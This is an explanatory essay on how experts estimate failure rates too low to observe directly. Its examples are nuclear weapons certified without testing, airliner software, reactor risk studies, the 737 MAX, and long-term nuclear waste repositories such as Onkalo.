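In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), George Miller, a former director of Livermore, argues that certifying weapons without test explosions is less of a change than it seems. He points out that there were never enough tests to establish any weapon's reliability statistically. With very few exceptions, the device tested differed from the weapon as the military would use it, so designers had to judge how far the result carried over. But a test could show that the designers were wrong. Since testing ended, the laboratories have declared the weapons reliable year after year, but this is not a record of successful predictions, because nobody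 has exploded a weapon to check.

The simulations can at least be compared with the archive of past tests. When testing was still allowed, designers often had to adjust their codes differently for each test, even within one family of designs. Miller reports that today's codes match the results for broad categories of weapon, often with no significant adjustment, though no single approach can yet reproduce the whole archive. Physicists have also solved a puzzle from the 1960s, when simulations of past tests seemed to violate conservation of energy. These are only hindcasts, but they are better evidence than hindcasts from a code adjusted separately for each test, because a code with fewer adjustable numbers is less likely to fit the data by accident.

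### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 Livermore and Los Alamos began to organise this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the method in 2004. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) explains the idea using a petrol engine as an example.

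A spark needs a certain minimum energy to ignite the fuel in a cylinder. If it falls short of this threshold, the fuel does not burn properly. If it is well above the threshold, the fuel burns and a stronger spark makes almost no difference. JASON calls a step like this a gate, and the sudden drop in output near the threshold a cliff. A nuclear weapon must pass through a series of gates, and the laboratories try to list every way it could fail at one of them. For each gate they work out a margin, M:

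M = nominal value − U − threshold

The nominal value is the spark's energy when everything works as designed. U is the uncertainty, or how far below the nominal value the energy might fall. Suppose the threshold is 20 millijoules, the nominal value is 50 and U is 10. The margin, M, is then 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 millijoules, and M/U is 2.

Whether a ratio of 2 is enough depends on how often a spark is much weaker than usual (the tails of the distribution). This engine misfires when a spark is more than 30 millijoules below the nominal value. In the second and third of the three engines in the table, about two-thirds of sparks are within 10 millijoules of the nominal value.

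| How the sparks vary | Misfires when M/U is 2 | M/U needed to keep misfires to 0.13 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than 10 millijoules too weak | None | Anything above 0 |
| Bell curve | 0.13 per cent | 2 |
| Lorentzian curve, with long tails | 5.7 per cent | About 127 |

A Lorentzian curve has a central peak like a bell curve's, but under it very weak sparks are far more common. JASON describes a long tail in everyday terms as the chance that something is "broken". For example, a cracked spark plug may give no spark, even if the good ones vary very little. Experts have too few data to measure the tails for the nuclear parts of a weapon, so the ratio is only as reliable as their estimates, which come from simulations and their own judgement.

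The ratio M/U also depends on how people combine uncertainties. Suppose the battery could weaken the spark by 6 millijoules and the plug by 8. If the two problems are independent, the usual method takes the square root of 6² + 8², which is 10. A more cautious method adds them to get 14. The margin then falls to 16 and M/U drops from 2 to 1.1, although nothing about the engine has changed. GAO found that Livermore and Los Alamos calculated and combined uncertainties differently, so similar ratios from the two laboratories did not necessarily mean similar confidence.

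For most of the possible failures that Eardley and colleagues heard about, M/U was between 2 and 10. One component's ratio was too low, so the laboratory changed the design, which greatly improved the ratio but slightly reduced the margin of another part. The method is probably most useful for finding weak points like this, but it doesn't protect against types of failure that nobody has listed.

JASON also suggested that an outside historian measure how often the experts are wrong by counting the US tests that surprised the people who planned them. From informal conversations at the laboratories, JASON estimated that there were about 24 such tests out of nearly 1,200, or 2 per cent. (On the official count of 1,054 tests, it would be 2.3 per cent.) Castle Bravo would be one of them. JASON thought that 2 per cent was probably too high for modern weapons, which designers had tested and analysed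 more carefully.

Even a rough figure is a good reason not to take the ratios literally. As with the safety reports on colliders, a 2 per cent chance that the analysis is badly wrong would matter much more than the 0.13 per cent failure rate calculated from the bell curve.

### Close enough to a tested design

Congress asked the National Research Council for a further review. The resulting report, *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, called the method "sound and valuable". But the laboratories' list of gates and margins was incomplete. The method also relied on expert judgement, so it would work only as long as the laboratories kept good weapon designers.

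The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* reports that the simulations left out some physical processes and treated others crudely, and that even the best computers could not run the most accurate models in enough detail. It also reports that the laboratories had not agreed whether the uncertainty, U, should mean one standard deviation or two, a choice that can halve the ratio of margin to uncertainty.

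The committee also showed that "90 per cent reliable" can mean two different things. In one case, manufacturing varies, and one device in ten fails. In the other, all the devices are practically identical, and there is a 10 per cent chance that none will work because scientists have misjudged a property of the material. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent in the first case, but leaves it at 90 per cent in the second. A country with many weapons can easily allow for occasional duds, but extra weapons of the same type don't protect it against a shared flaw.

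At the time, the government was considering a new warhead that it hoped to deploy without testing. The committee concluded in the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* that the laboratories could in principle certify such a weapon, but only if it was sufficiently "close" to designs they had already tested. They would also need M/U ratios above about 3. (This is the same as JASON's 2, because the committee did not subtract U when calculating the margin. In the engine example, its ratio would be 30 ÷ 10.)

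Certification depends on how closely a new weapon resembles tested ones, because the other evidence depends on that resemblance too. Comparing a simulation with an old test shows the simulation's error for that test. To conclude that the error will be similarly small for a new weapon, someone must argue that the new weapon resembles the old one in the ways that matter. The designers' judgement has the same limit, since they or their teachers learned it from the archived tests.

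The committee strongly preferred interpolation, where a new design lies between tested ones, to extrapolation, where it lies outside their range. The two are easy to tell apart for a single property, such as the energy of a spark. But a design can be within the tested range on every property and still combine them in a way nobody has tried. Ten properties that can each be high or low have 1,024 possible combinations, nearly as many as the nuclear tests the United States has conducted.

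The direction of a change matters as well as its size. A large change that moves a design away from a cliff may be safer than a small one that moves it closer. A change can also have opposite effects at different gates. For example, it may make a weapon more likely to work when intended but less safe in an accident. The committee found that the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness. It suggested some statistical measures of distance as a starting point, but expected expert judgement always to play a large part.

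One new design, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, worked without a test. Designers predicted the yields of the first nuclear weapons to within a factor of two. That was remarkable without test data, but today's military would not accept such a large error.

Old designs raise the same problem, because ageing and repairs make a weapon different from the one that designers tested. In *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), the physicists John Hopkins and David Sharp point out that nearly all the archived data come from newly made devices. They add that designers often optimised these weapons to fit tight limits on size and weight, so a small defect could seriously reduce performance. Miller replies that scientists can measure many effects of ageing directly, and that refurbished weapons are no more "new" than a restored 1980s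 Chevrolet. But Miller also says the laboratories are starting to consider designs that differ in some details from any they have tested. They will have to rely more on the argument from closeness for these designs than they did for refurbished weapons.

### Predicting fusion with a laser

Experiments at the National Ignition Facility at Livermore provide an outside check on this kind of simulation. Its 192 laser beams compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until some of the nuclei fuse. The goal was ignition, usually defined as getting more energy from fusion than the laser delivers to the target. The codes that predict these experiments cover much of the same physics as weapons codes, but their predictions can soon be compared with results, unlike predictions about a warhead.

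The early predictions failed. Simulations had suggested that the laser was powerful enough for ignition, and in 2005 JASON expected the facility to be trying for it by 2010. A dedicated campaign ended in 2012 without achieving it. Researchers then spent ten years changing the capsules and the laser pulses and correcting their models with data from each shot that fell short. On 5 December 2022, 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

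By then the forecasts had also improved. Before the successful shot, a Livermore team that combined simulations with earlier results put the chance of ignition at more than 70 per cent. But this was a much easier prediction than the original one, because a shot in August 2021 had already produced about 1.3 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy.

The failure shows that skilled people with excellent computers can be confidently wrong when they extrapolate beyond their data, which is a good reason to take the committee's condition about closeness seriously. It does not show that the weapons codes are wrong about warheads. Those codes can be checked against an archive of full-scale tests, whereas nobody had fired a laser of that energy at such a capsule before the first ignition attempts. The facility also helps with weapons more directly, by letting scientists study materials at the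 temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion.

### The dispute over new tests

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced an order to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) notes that Russia had just announced tests of a new cruise missile and an underwater weapon. Russia had tested delivery systems rather than warheads, and it was unclear whether Trump wanted nuclear explosions.

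Officials have since said that the weapons do not need explosive tests. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to command US nuclear forces, endorsed the government's latest finding that the weapons are safe and reliable without them, according to Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026). In May the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that explosive testing was not needed to assure reliability, but that the president might have "other reasons" for a test, according to *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed* (2026), from Senator Jacky Rosen's office. At the same hearing Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories, agreed with Wright on the technical question but said there was also "a geopolitical and a political component",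 as TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* reports.

The political argument is mainly about China and Russia. *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that in February the United States accused China of secretly conducting at least one test, which China denied. Later that month, according to ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026), a State Department official said the United States was ready to match such tests with its own low-yield tests. In March another official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that not testing left the country at an "intolerable disadvantage". The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* adds that some experts have challenged the allegations against China and Russia. Other supporters of testing think a test would help the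 United States negotiate a treaty limiting all three countries' arsenals.

Opponents expect the opposite effect. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that Russia and China would respond with tests of their own and gain more from them, because the United States has already conducted far more tests and has better computers. None of this is about whether an old warhead would work. Low-yield tests would not help much to answer that question, since Miller says that tests with smaller yields provide less useful data.

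There is also a technical case for testing. Miller's paper is a reply to the analyst Mark Schneider, who compared stockpile stewardship to putting aircraft into service without a test flight. Miller answers that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time, though their makers still test them. Schneider also complained that the laboratories have a vested interest in the present system. The concern is fair, because the laboratories both assess the weapons and receive the money for stewardship research, but it does not show that their conclusions are wrong.

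Hopkins and Sharp argue that the only decisive way to show that a simulation can predict how aged weapons will perform is to build up a record of correct predictions about them, which is impossible without tests. They also argue that designers have lowered their standard of proof, from direct evidence that a weapon works to a lack of evidence that it doesn't. In the past, some serious faults came to light only because of a nuclear test.

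How much a new test would reveal depends on the kind of fault. If the worry is that one device in ten would fail, a single success is little evidence against it. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2 per cent of weapons would fail takes about 150 tests without a failure, so JASON thought that even a return to testing would not provide enough data for statistics. But if every weapon of one type might share the same flaw, one full-scale test of an aged weapon could almost settle whether they do.

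The laboratories would ask for a test if they found a problem they could not resolve any other way. Hopkins and Sharp worry more about problems that nobody suspects, which this policy would miss. Miller answers that the remaining risk is already minimal and that a test would not reduce it much. This judgement about margins relies on the same simulations and experts that Hopkins and Sharp want to check. When officials say there is no technical need for a test, they mean that they are confident enough without one, even if they could learn something from it. A reply to Hopkins and Sharp in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts that tests would increase technical confidence and asks how much they would harm national security.

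A full underground test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare, and a simple one six to ten months, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 38*. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve detection of other countries' small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). By early December, the United States had not announced a nuclear explosion or a date for one.

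## Failure rates too low to measure in aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators want each critical system in an airliner to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers are free to test a flight computer for as long as they like, but no test could last long enough to show that it meets this limit. The limit is less extreme than it sounds, because airliners fly so many hours in total. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure of a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

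### A billion hours without a failure

The rule that put a limit on the danger from colliders also applies here, with operating hours in place of collisions. If a system fails at a constant average rate and has run for T hours without failing, that rate is below about 3/T per hour, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours therefore takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 34 years, but a single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

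Bayesian analysis does no better. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, should give even odds that the system will run another 1,000 hours without failing. Anyone who expects a million failure-free hours after that test must have expected them almost as strongly before it.

The problem is worst for software. Metal parts wear out in ways that engineers can measure and guard against with thicker metal, but a software fault is a mistake in the design. It is there from the first day and has no effect until a particular combination of inputs triggers it. Testing and fixing helps a lot at first, because the faults that show up most often are found first. The rest are much harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

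Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority answer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how often such a system would fail. If each version gives a wrong answer on one run in a million, and the errors are independent, at least two versions will be wrong together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, that is one failure in roughly 93 million hours. But if all three versions always go wrong on the same inputs, the system will fail about every 12 days.

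Separately written versions of a program fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately may make mistakes on the same ones. Measuring how often very reliable versions fail together would require running them for about as long as a direct test of the failure rate would have taken.

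Butler and Finelli concluded that there was no feasible way to show by experiment that life-critical software meets such requirements. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that even if engineers built software that good, they would not know it until the software had been in use for a very long time. Regulators had already partly accepted this. The certification guidelines for airliner software set no numerical failure rate and specified good practice instead. British nuclear guidelines capped the reliability that could be claimed for safety software at one failure in 10,000 demands, which in practice means having a separate backup.

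### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers estimate the failure rate of a whole reactor from the failure rates of its parts. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from one failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the faults that could cause it. Analysts multiply the probabilities of faults that must happen together. They add the probabilities when any one fault would be enough, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

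Here is an example with invented numbers. A reactor loses its outside electricity once in ten years and then depends on emergency cooling. The cooling fails if both of its diesel generators fail, or if the pump they drive fails. Each generator fails one time in 100 and the pump one time in 100,000. If the fuel melts, the containment building releases radioactivity one time in ten.

| Step | Generators fail independently | One generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both |
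|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108 |
| Emergency cooling fails | 0.00011 | 0.00109 |
| Fuel melts | Once in 91,000 years | Once in 9,200 years |
| Radioactivity escapes | Once in 910,000 years | Once in 92,000 years |

The shared cause might be a flood, a bad batch of fuel or a technician who makes the same mistake on both generators. It makes a meltdown ten times as likely, even though each generator is as reliable as before. The error from assuming that generators fail independently grows as more are added. With three, the calculated chance of losing them all is one in a million, but the shared cause keeps the actual chance at about one in 1,000.

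### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission said of the probability of a major reactor accident that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Fifteen years later the commission began calculating this probability. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the work, published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975.

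American plants of the relevant kind had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. By the 3/T rule, this showed only that the core melt rate was below about one in 67 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team used fault and event trees to estimate a rate 300 times lower, one in 20,000 reactor-years. The summary gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. It also put an American's yearly chance of being killed by an accident at any of 100 reactors at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 2 million for lightning.

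Critics attacked these figures, and the regulators asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made the estimates too high, but had not dealt properly with failures that had a shared cause, which made them too low. The panel also doubted that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the team had claimed, and thought that no tree could ever be complete. The weapons laboratories have the same problem with their lists of ways a warhead might fail.

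In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary. The industry gave the criticism less weight. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the true risk was most likely a twelfth of the study's figure, but even this defence found the study's error bars 13 times too small.

### Counting meltdowns

On 28 March 1979, two months after the commission's statement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a badly run safety test. In 2011 a tsunami, a shared cause of the kind Lewis's panel had worried about, flooded the backup generators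 at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactor cores melted.

By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, including some 3,700 in the United States. The observed rate depends on what one counts:

| What counts as an accident | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor that melted at the three sites | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | About 0.1 per cent |
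| Each site once | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | About 4 per cent |
| American plants only | 1 | 1 in 3,700 | About 17 per cent |

The first row overstates the case against the estimate, because its last column treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent. Published figures also vary. In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) cites one of about 1 in 3,000 and another of 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 3,600.

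The 1975 estimate covered only American water-cooled reactors, as its defenders can fairly point out. Chernobyl had a very different design and no Western-style containment building. After both Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts elsewhere stressed how little those plants resembled their own. Downer answers that the rule has to work in both directions. If an accident at a different sort of reactor is not evidence of danger, then accident-free years at such reactors are not evidence of safety either, and each design has only its own short record. The American record, with one meltdown, is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 660 and 1 in 150,000, so it neither confirms nor refutes the estimate by Rasmussen's team.

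Reactors may also have become safer, because operators changed equipment and training after each accident. Since Fukushima, the world's reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. But by the 3/T rule, this only puts the rate below 1 in 2,000 reactor-years, which doesn't rule out the old rate of 1 in 2,900.

### What airliners have that reactors lack

Airliners are a puzzle for anyone who accepts this argument. Regulators approve them using the same sort of tests and fault trees, yet the approved aircraft are about as reliable as promised. Someone who took one random flight a day would have to fly for about 19,000 years, or 7 million flights, before a fatal crash became more likely than not. In a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer notes that the 1929 accident rate would mean over 7,000 fatal crashes a year today.

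Downer argues, at book length in *Rational Accidents* (2024), that the predictions do not owe their accuracy to the official calculations. The tests behind those calculations involve too many debatable choices to justify confidence at the level of one in a billion. To check that an engine can survive swallowing a bird, for example, engineers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, and they have argued for years about how many birds to use, what kind, and how fast to fire them.

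Downer argues that regulators actually rely on the record of earlier aircraft. They look at how the previous model performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new model to do about as well. The weapons laboratories make the same argument from closeness, but aircraft regulators have far more data because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost around the clock.

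Forecasting failure rates too low to measure works for airliners only because manufacturers change their designs slowly. Electronic flight controls and composite materials could both save a lot of weight, but airliner manufacturers waited until air forces had used them for decades. Slow change also keeps old lessons useful. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s after cracks spread from the corners of openings in the cabin, a weakness that pressure tests had missed, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Investigators have been collecting such lessons for about seventy years, and many are so specific that they would be useless for a very different aircraft.

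Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, in 2000. If Concorde had been as safe as the flights in the 19,000-year example, the chance of even one fatal crash would have been under 1 per cent. That is decent evidence that Concorde was less safe, though it rests on a single crash.

Downer argues that reactors are more like Concorde. Only about 400 existed in 2011, they were of several basic types and generations, and builders adapt each one to its site. Some newer designs have calculated meltdown rates below one in a million per year, which, as in Weinberg's example, no feasible amount of experience could confirm. Regulators have to predict the reliability of reactors from tests and models, which they only appear to do for aircraft.

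Downer also argues, less convincingly, that reactors should be less reliable than airliners because their designers have had fewer failures to learn from. One meltdown in 3,000 reactor-years is one in 26 million hours. If an average flight lasts two hours, the 7 million flights per fatal crash come to 14 million hours, so meltdowns have been at least as rare per hour as fatal crashes. The comparison is rough, because many crashes have nothing to do with a faulty aircraft, and a meltdown can do far more damage than a crash. Reactor engineers also have long records for pumps and valves, and they study near misses. Downer's argument is much stronger as a claim about what anyone can know in advance than as a claim about which machine is safer.

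### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX was the latest version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s, so its safety should have been easy to predict from past experience.

The Ford School's *Boeing 737 Max* explains how a modest change led to a new hazard. Boeing wanted larger, more efficient engines, but the 737 sits low, so it had to mount them further forward on the wings. This made the nose tend to rise at some stages of flight. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down, and regulators certified the aircraft through a lighter process meant for designs largely unchanged from approved ones. Advisor Perspectives' *When Accountants Design Aircraft* (2022) adds that MCAS took its data from a single sensor and that the flight manual mentioned MCAS only in the index. When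 the sensor gave a false reading, the software forced the nose down.

The case supports part of Downer's argument. A long service record is evidence only about features that have not changed, so the record of earlier 737s contained no information about MCAS. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer writes that regulators can require closer scrutiny of new designs than of light modifications but can never define a light modification exactly. The fault was also discovered within two years of the aircraft's entry into service because airlines were flying hundreds of them, whereas a similar fault in a reactor might go unnoticed for decades.

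But the 737 MAX crashes also expose a weakness in the argument. The good safety record of airliners depends on how companies behave, which can change even if the rules don't. Downer accepts this, and blames the crashes on avoidable design errors and on a company where managers had come to have more influence than engineers. In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. If predictions are only as good as a manufacturer's practices, someone has to keep checking those practices. The crash rate is a slow way to do this, because it rises only after people have died.

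Even a simple fault tree shows that one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, so seeing the danger did not require billions of hours of flight experience. Boeing's analysts rated a false activation as less than catastrophic because they assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds.

### Finding weak points

The main reply to sceptics about risk analysis is that a tree can reveal a weak point even if nobody should believe its estimate of the total risk. Lewis and colleagues took this view. Despite their criticisms, they called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk, while regulators were paying more attention to large pipe breaks. Their panel complained in September 1978 that research and regulation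 still did not reflect this finding. Six months later, a routine disturbance, a small leak and human error combined at Three Mile Island.

Designers use the method in the same way. According to EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, engineers ran such studies while designing a reactor for Britain, to avoid leaving some of its systems much weaker than others. In the invented example above, suppose the shared cause is flooding. Adding a third generator on the same low ground would only cut the chance of losing the cooling from 0.00109 to 0.00101. Moving one of the two generators uphill would cut it to about 0.00011. Moving the generator is the better option even if every number in the tree is wrong by a factor of three.

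Comparisons between options remain valid when an error affects all of them alike, but not when the analysis omits a way the system can fail. An analyst who had left out the flood would have recommended the third generator and reported a hundredfold improvement in the backup power supply. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, complains that reactor studies assume whole classes of problems won't occur, including design faults, damage from ageing and failure of the main pressure vessel. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's panel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience.

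The totals matter most when governments use them to decide what not to prepare for. By the argument-failure formula, a calculated risk of one in a million means little if there is a one in 100 chance that the tree has left out something important. Downer criticizes American officials for treating large meltdowns as too unlikely to plan for. They designed evacuation plans around small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima their fallout models reached only 50 miles. Operators also commonly build several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the others. Downer wants regulators to study again what a meltdown would do, as well as how likely it is. They studied the effects in 1957, when they admitted that they did not know the odds.

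## Nuclear waste repositories and predictions over 100,000 years

A nuclear reactor runs for decades, but its used fuel stays dangerous for far longer. Some radioactive substances in the fuel decay quickly, such as caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years (half of any amount decays in that time). Only about one ten-billionth of it is left after 1,000 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so about 6 per cent remains after 100,000 years, and 96 per cent of iodine-129 remains even after a million years.

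Several countries plan to bury spent nuclear fuel hundreds of metres underground in repositories that nobody will need to guard or maintain after they close. Regulators want evidence beforehand that the fuel will stay isolated for 100,000 years or more, whereas the oldest writing is about 5,000 years old.

### Onkalo

Finland is the furthest ahead in disposing of spent nuclear fuel. Posiva, a company owned by two Finnish nuclear power producers, has built a repository called Onkalo on the island of Olkiluoto. Workers will seal the fuel in iron canisters with a copper shell five centimetres thick and lower them into holes in the bedrock, about 430 metres down. The iron withstands pressure and the copper resists corrosion. Each canister will be surrounded by bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, which slows the flow of water and cushions the canister if the rock shifts. If a canister leaks,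 the clay and the rock should delay whatever escapes.

Rasilainen, Vuori and colleagues (2013) point out that the burden of proof is on the company applying for the licence. Posiva applied at the end of 2021, and the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, was supposed to respond within two years. It took until August 2026, partly because Posiva had replaced the clay in its original design. In a December 2025 notice, *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi*, STUK explained that the new clay's effect on long-term safety still needed assessing. According to Nuclear News' *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026), STUK found that the repository met the requirements after looking at least 100,000 years ahead and up to a million.

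Finland's government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, the world's first for a used-fuel repository. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva can't start until STUK makes a final inspection, and that the company has given no start date. Posiva plans to bury about 3,300 canisters, at most 60 a year, and close the repository in the 2120s. It must also update its argument for long-term safety within ten years.

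### From a list of hazards to a dose

That argument is called a safety case. Posiva's *Interim Summary Report* (2010) defines it as the evidence, analyses and arguments that support both the repository's safety and the experts' level of confidence in it. Analysts build one in four steps.

1. They list the features, events and processes that could matter, such as a fracture in the rock, an earthquake or the slow corrosion of copper.
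2. They combine these into scenarios. STUK's *Guide YVL D.5 Disposal of Nuclear Waste* requires a base scenario in which every barrier works as intended, variants in which some barriers do worse, and disturbance scenarios for rare events.
3. For each scenario, they calculate how much radioactive material would escape, where water would carry it and what dose people would receive.
4. They compare the results with legal limits.

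Many of the scenarios for Olkiluoto involve ice ages. In a joint safety study of the site, Posiva and SKB, the Swedish company that developed this type of repository, expected most canisters to stay sealed for a very long time but could not exclude one or more failures within a million years. According to another SKB report from that work, the two main concerns are that meltwater from an ice sheet might wash away some of the clay and that earthquakes after the ice retreats might break canisters.

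A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a leak becomes a dose. Suppose a canister contains 3 billion becquerels of iodine-129 (one becquerel is one decay per second). After the canister fails, a millionth of the iodine escapes each year, or 3,000 becquerels, and mixes with the 1,000 cubic metres of groundwater that feed a village well. Each cubic metre then contains 3 becquerels. A villager who drinks 0.6 cubic metres a year swallows 1.8 becquerels. Each becquerel gives a dose of about 0.00011 millisieverts, so the yearly dose is about 0.0002 millisieverts. The Finnish limit is 500 times higher, at 0.1 millisieverts a year. That limit is about 4 per cent of what the average person receives from natural sources.

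If canisters fail one at a time over hundreds of thousands of years, the radiation dose stays tiny. But if all 3,300 leaked into the same well at once, the dose would be about 0.65 millisieverts, more than six times the limit. The greatest danger is a single cause that makes many canisters fail together, such as copper behaving differently than predicted.

The dose also depends on where people live and what they eat, which nobody can predict for 100,000 years. The Finnish guide deals with this partly through standard assumptions. Analysts imagine a family or small village that grows its own food near the site, with a shallow well and a small lake, and may assume that people's habits stay as they are now. The dose limit applies only for as long as analysts can estimate exposure reliably, which must be at least several thousand years. After that, the guide limits the amount of each radioactive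 substance that reaches the surface environment. For iodine-129, the limit is 100 million becquerels a year. These releases are easier to calculate than doses because they depend on the canisters, the clay and the rock, but not on what people eat.

### Yucca Mountain's million years

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a dose limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year for a planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The limit originally covered only 10,000 years, because the EPA considered longer forecasts too uncertain to use in deciding whether to license the repository.

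Congress, however, had told the EPA in 1992 to base its standard on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 an academy committee found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years. It judged the geology stable enough to assess for about a million years, and thought the highest doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after closure. A repository could therefore pass a 10,000-year standard just because its canisters would start leaking later.

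In July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's 10,000-year compliance period for the Yucca Mountain repository because the agency had not followed the National Academy of Sciences' advice, as the law required. The court did not rule on how far ahead geologists can predict. In 2008 the EPA kept its existing dose limit for the first 10,000 years and added a looser limit of 1 millisievert a year for the rest of the million years. It gave growing uncertainty as one reason for the looser limit, although greater uncertainty could also justify a wider safety margin. In its licence application, the Department of Energy estimated the highest average dose at about 0.02 millisieverts a year, well within both limits. The Obama administration abandoned the project before regulators had decided on the application.

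### Reactors two billion years old

No experiment can run for 100,000 years, but a natural analogue of a waste repository has lasted much longer. In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon contained slightly less uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, than normal. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium today, but two billion years ago it made up about 3.7 per cent, roughly the same share as in modern reactor fuel. Groundwater seeped into the rich ore and slowed the neutrons, which let chain reactions run on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. The reactions used up some of the uranium-235 and produced much the same waste as a nuclear power station.

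Researchers can still trace that waste. *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (2014) reports that the uranium and most of the rare earth elements (a group of metals that includes many fission products) have hardly moved since, and describes this as one of the most surprising early findings. The finding supports the claim that uranium oxide can hold on to heavy elements for a very long time if the groundwater contains little oxygen. It was also a fair indirect test, because researchers could have found that the elements had washed away.

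The comparison is weaker for other parts of a repository. Oklo had no copper canisters, and modern fuel is more radioactive and gives off more heat. Some of Oklo's waste also escaped, including the gases and much of the iodine. That loss is a reason for concern because iodine-129 is among the largest contributors to the doses in many safety cases.

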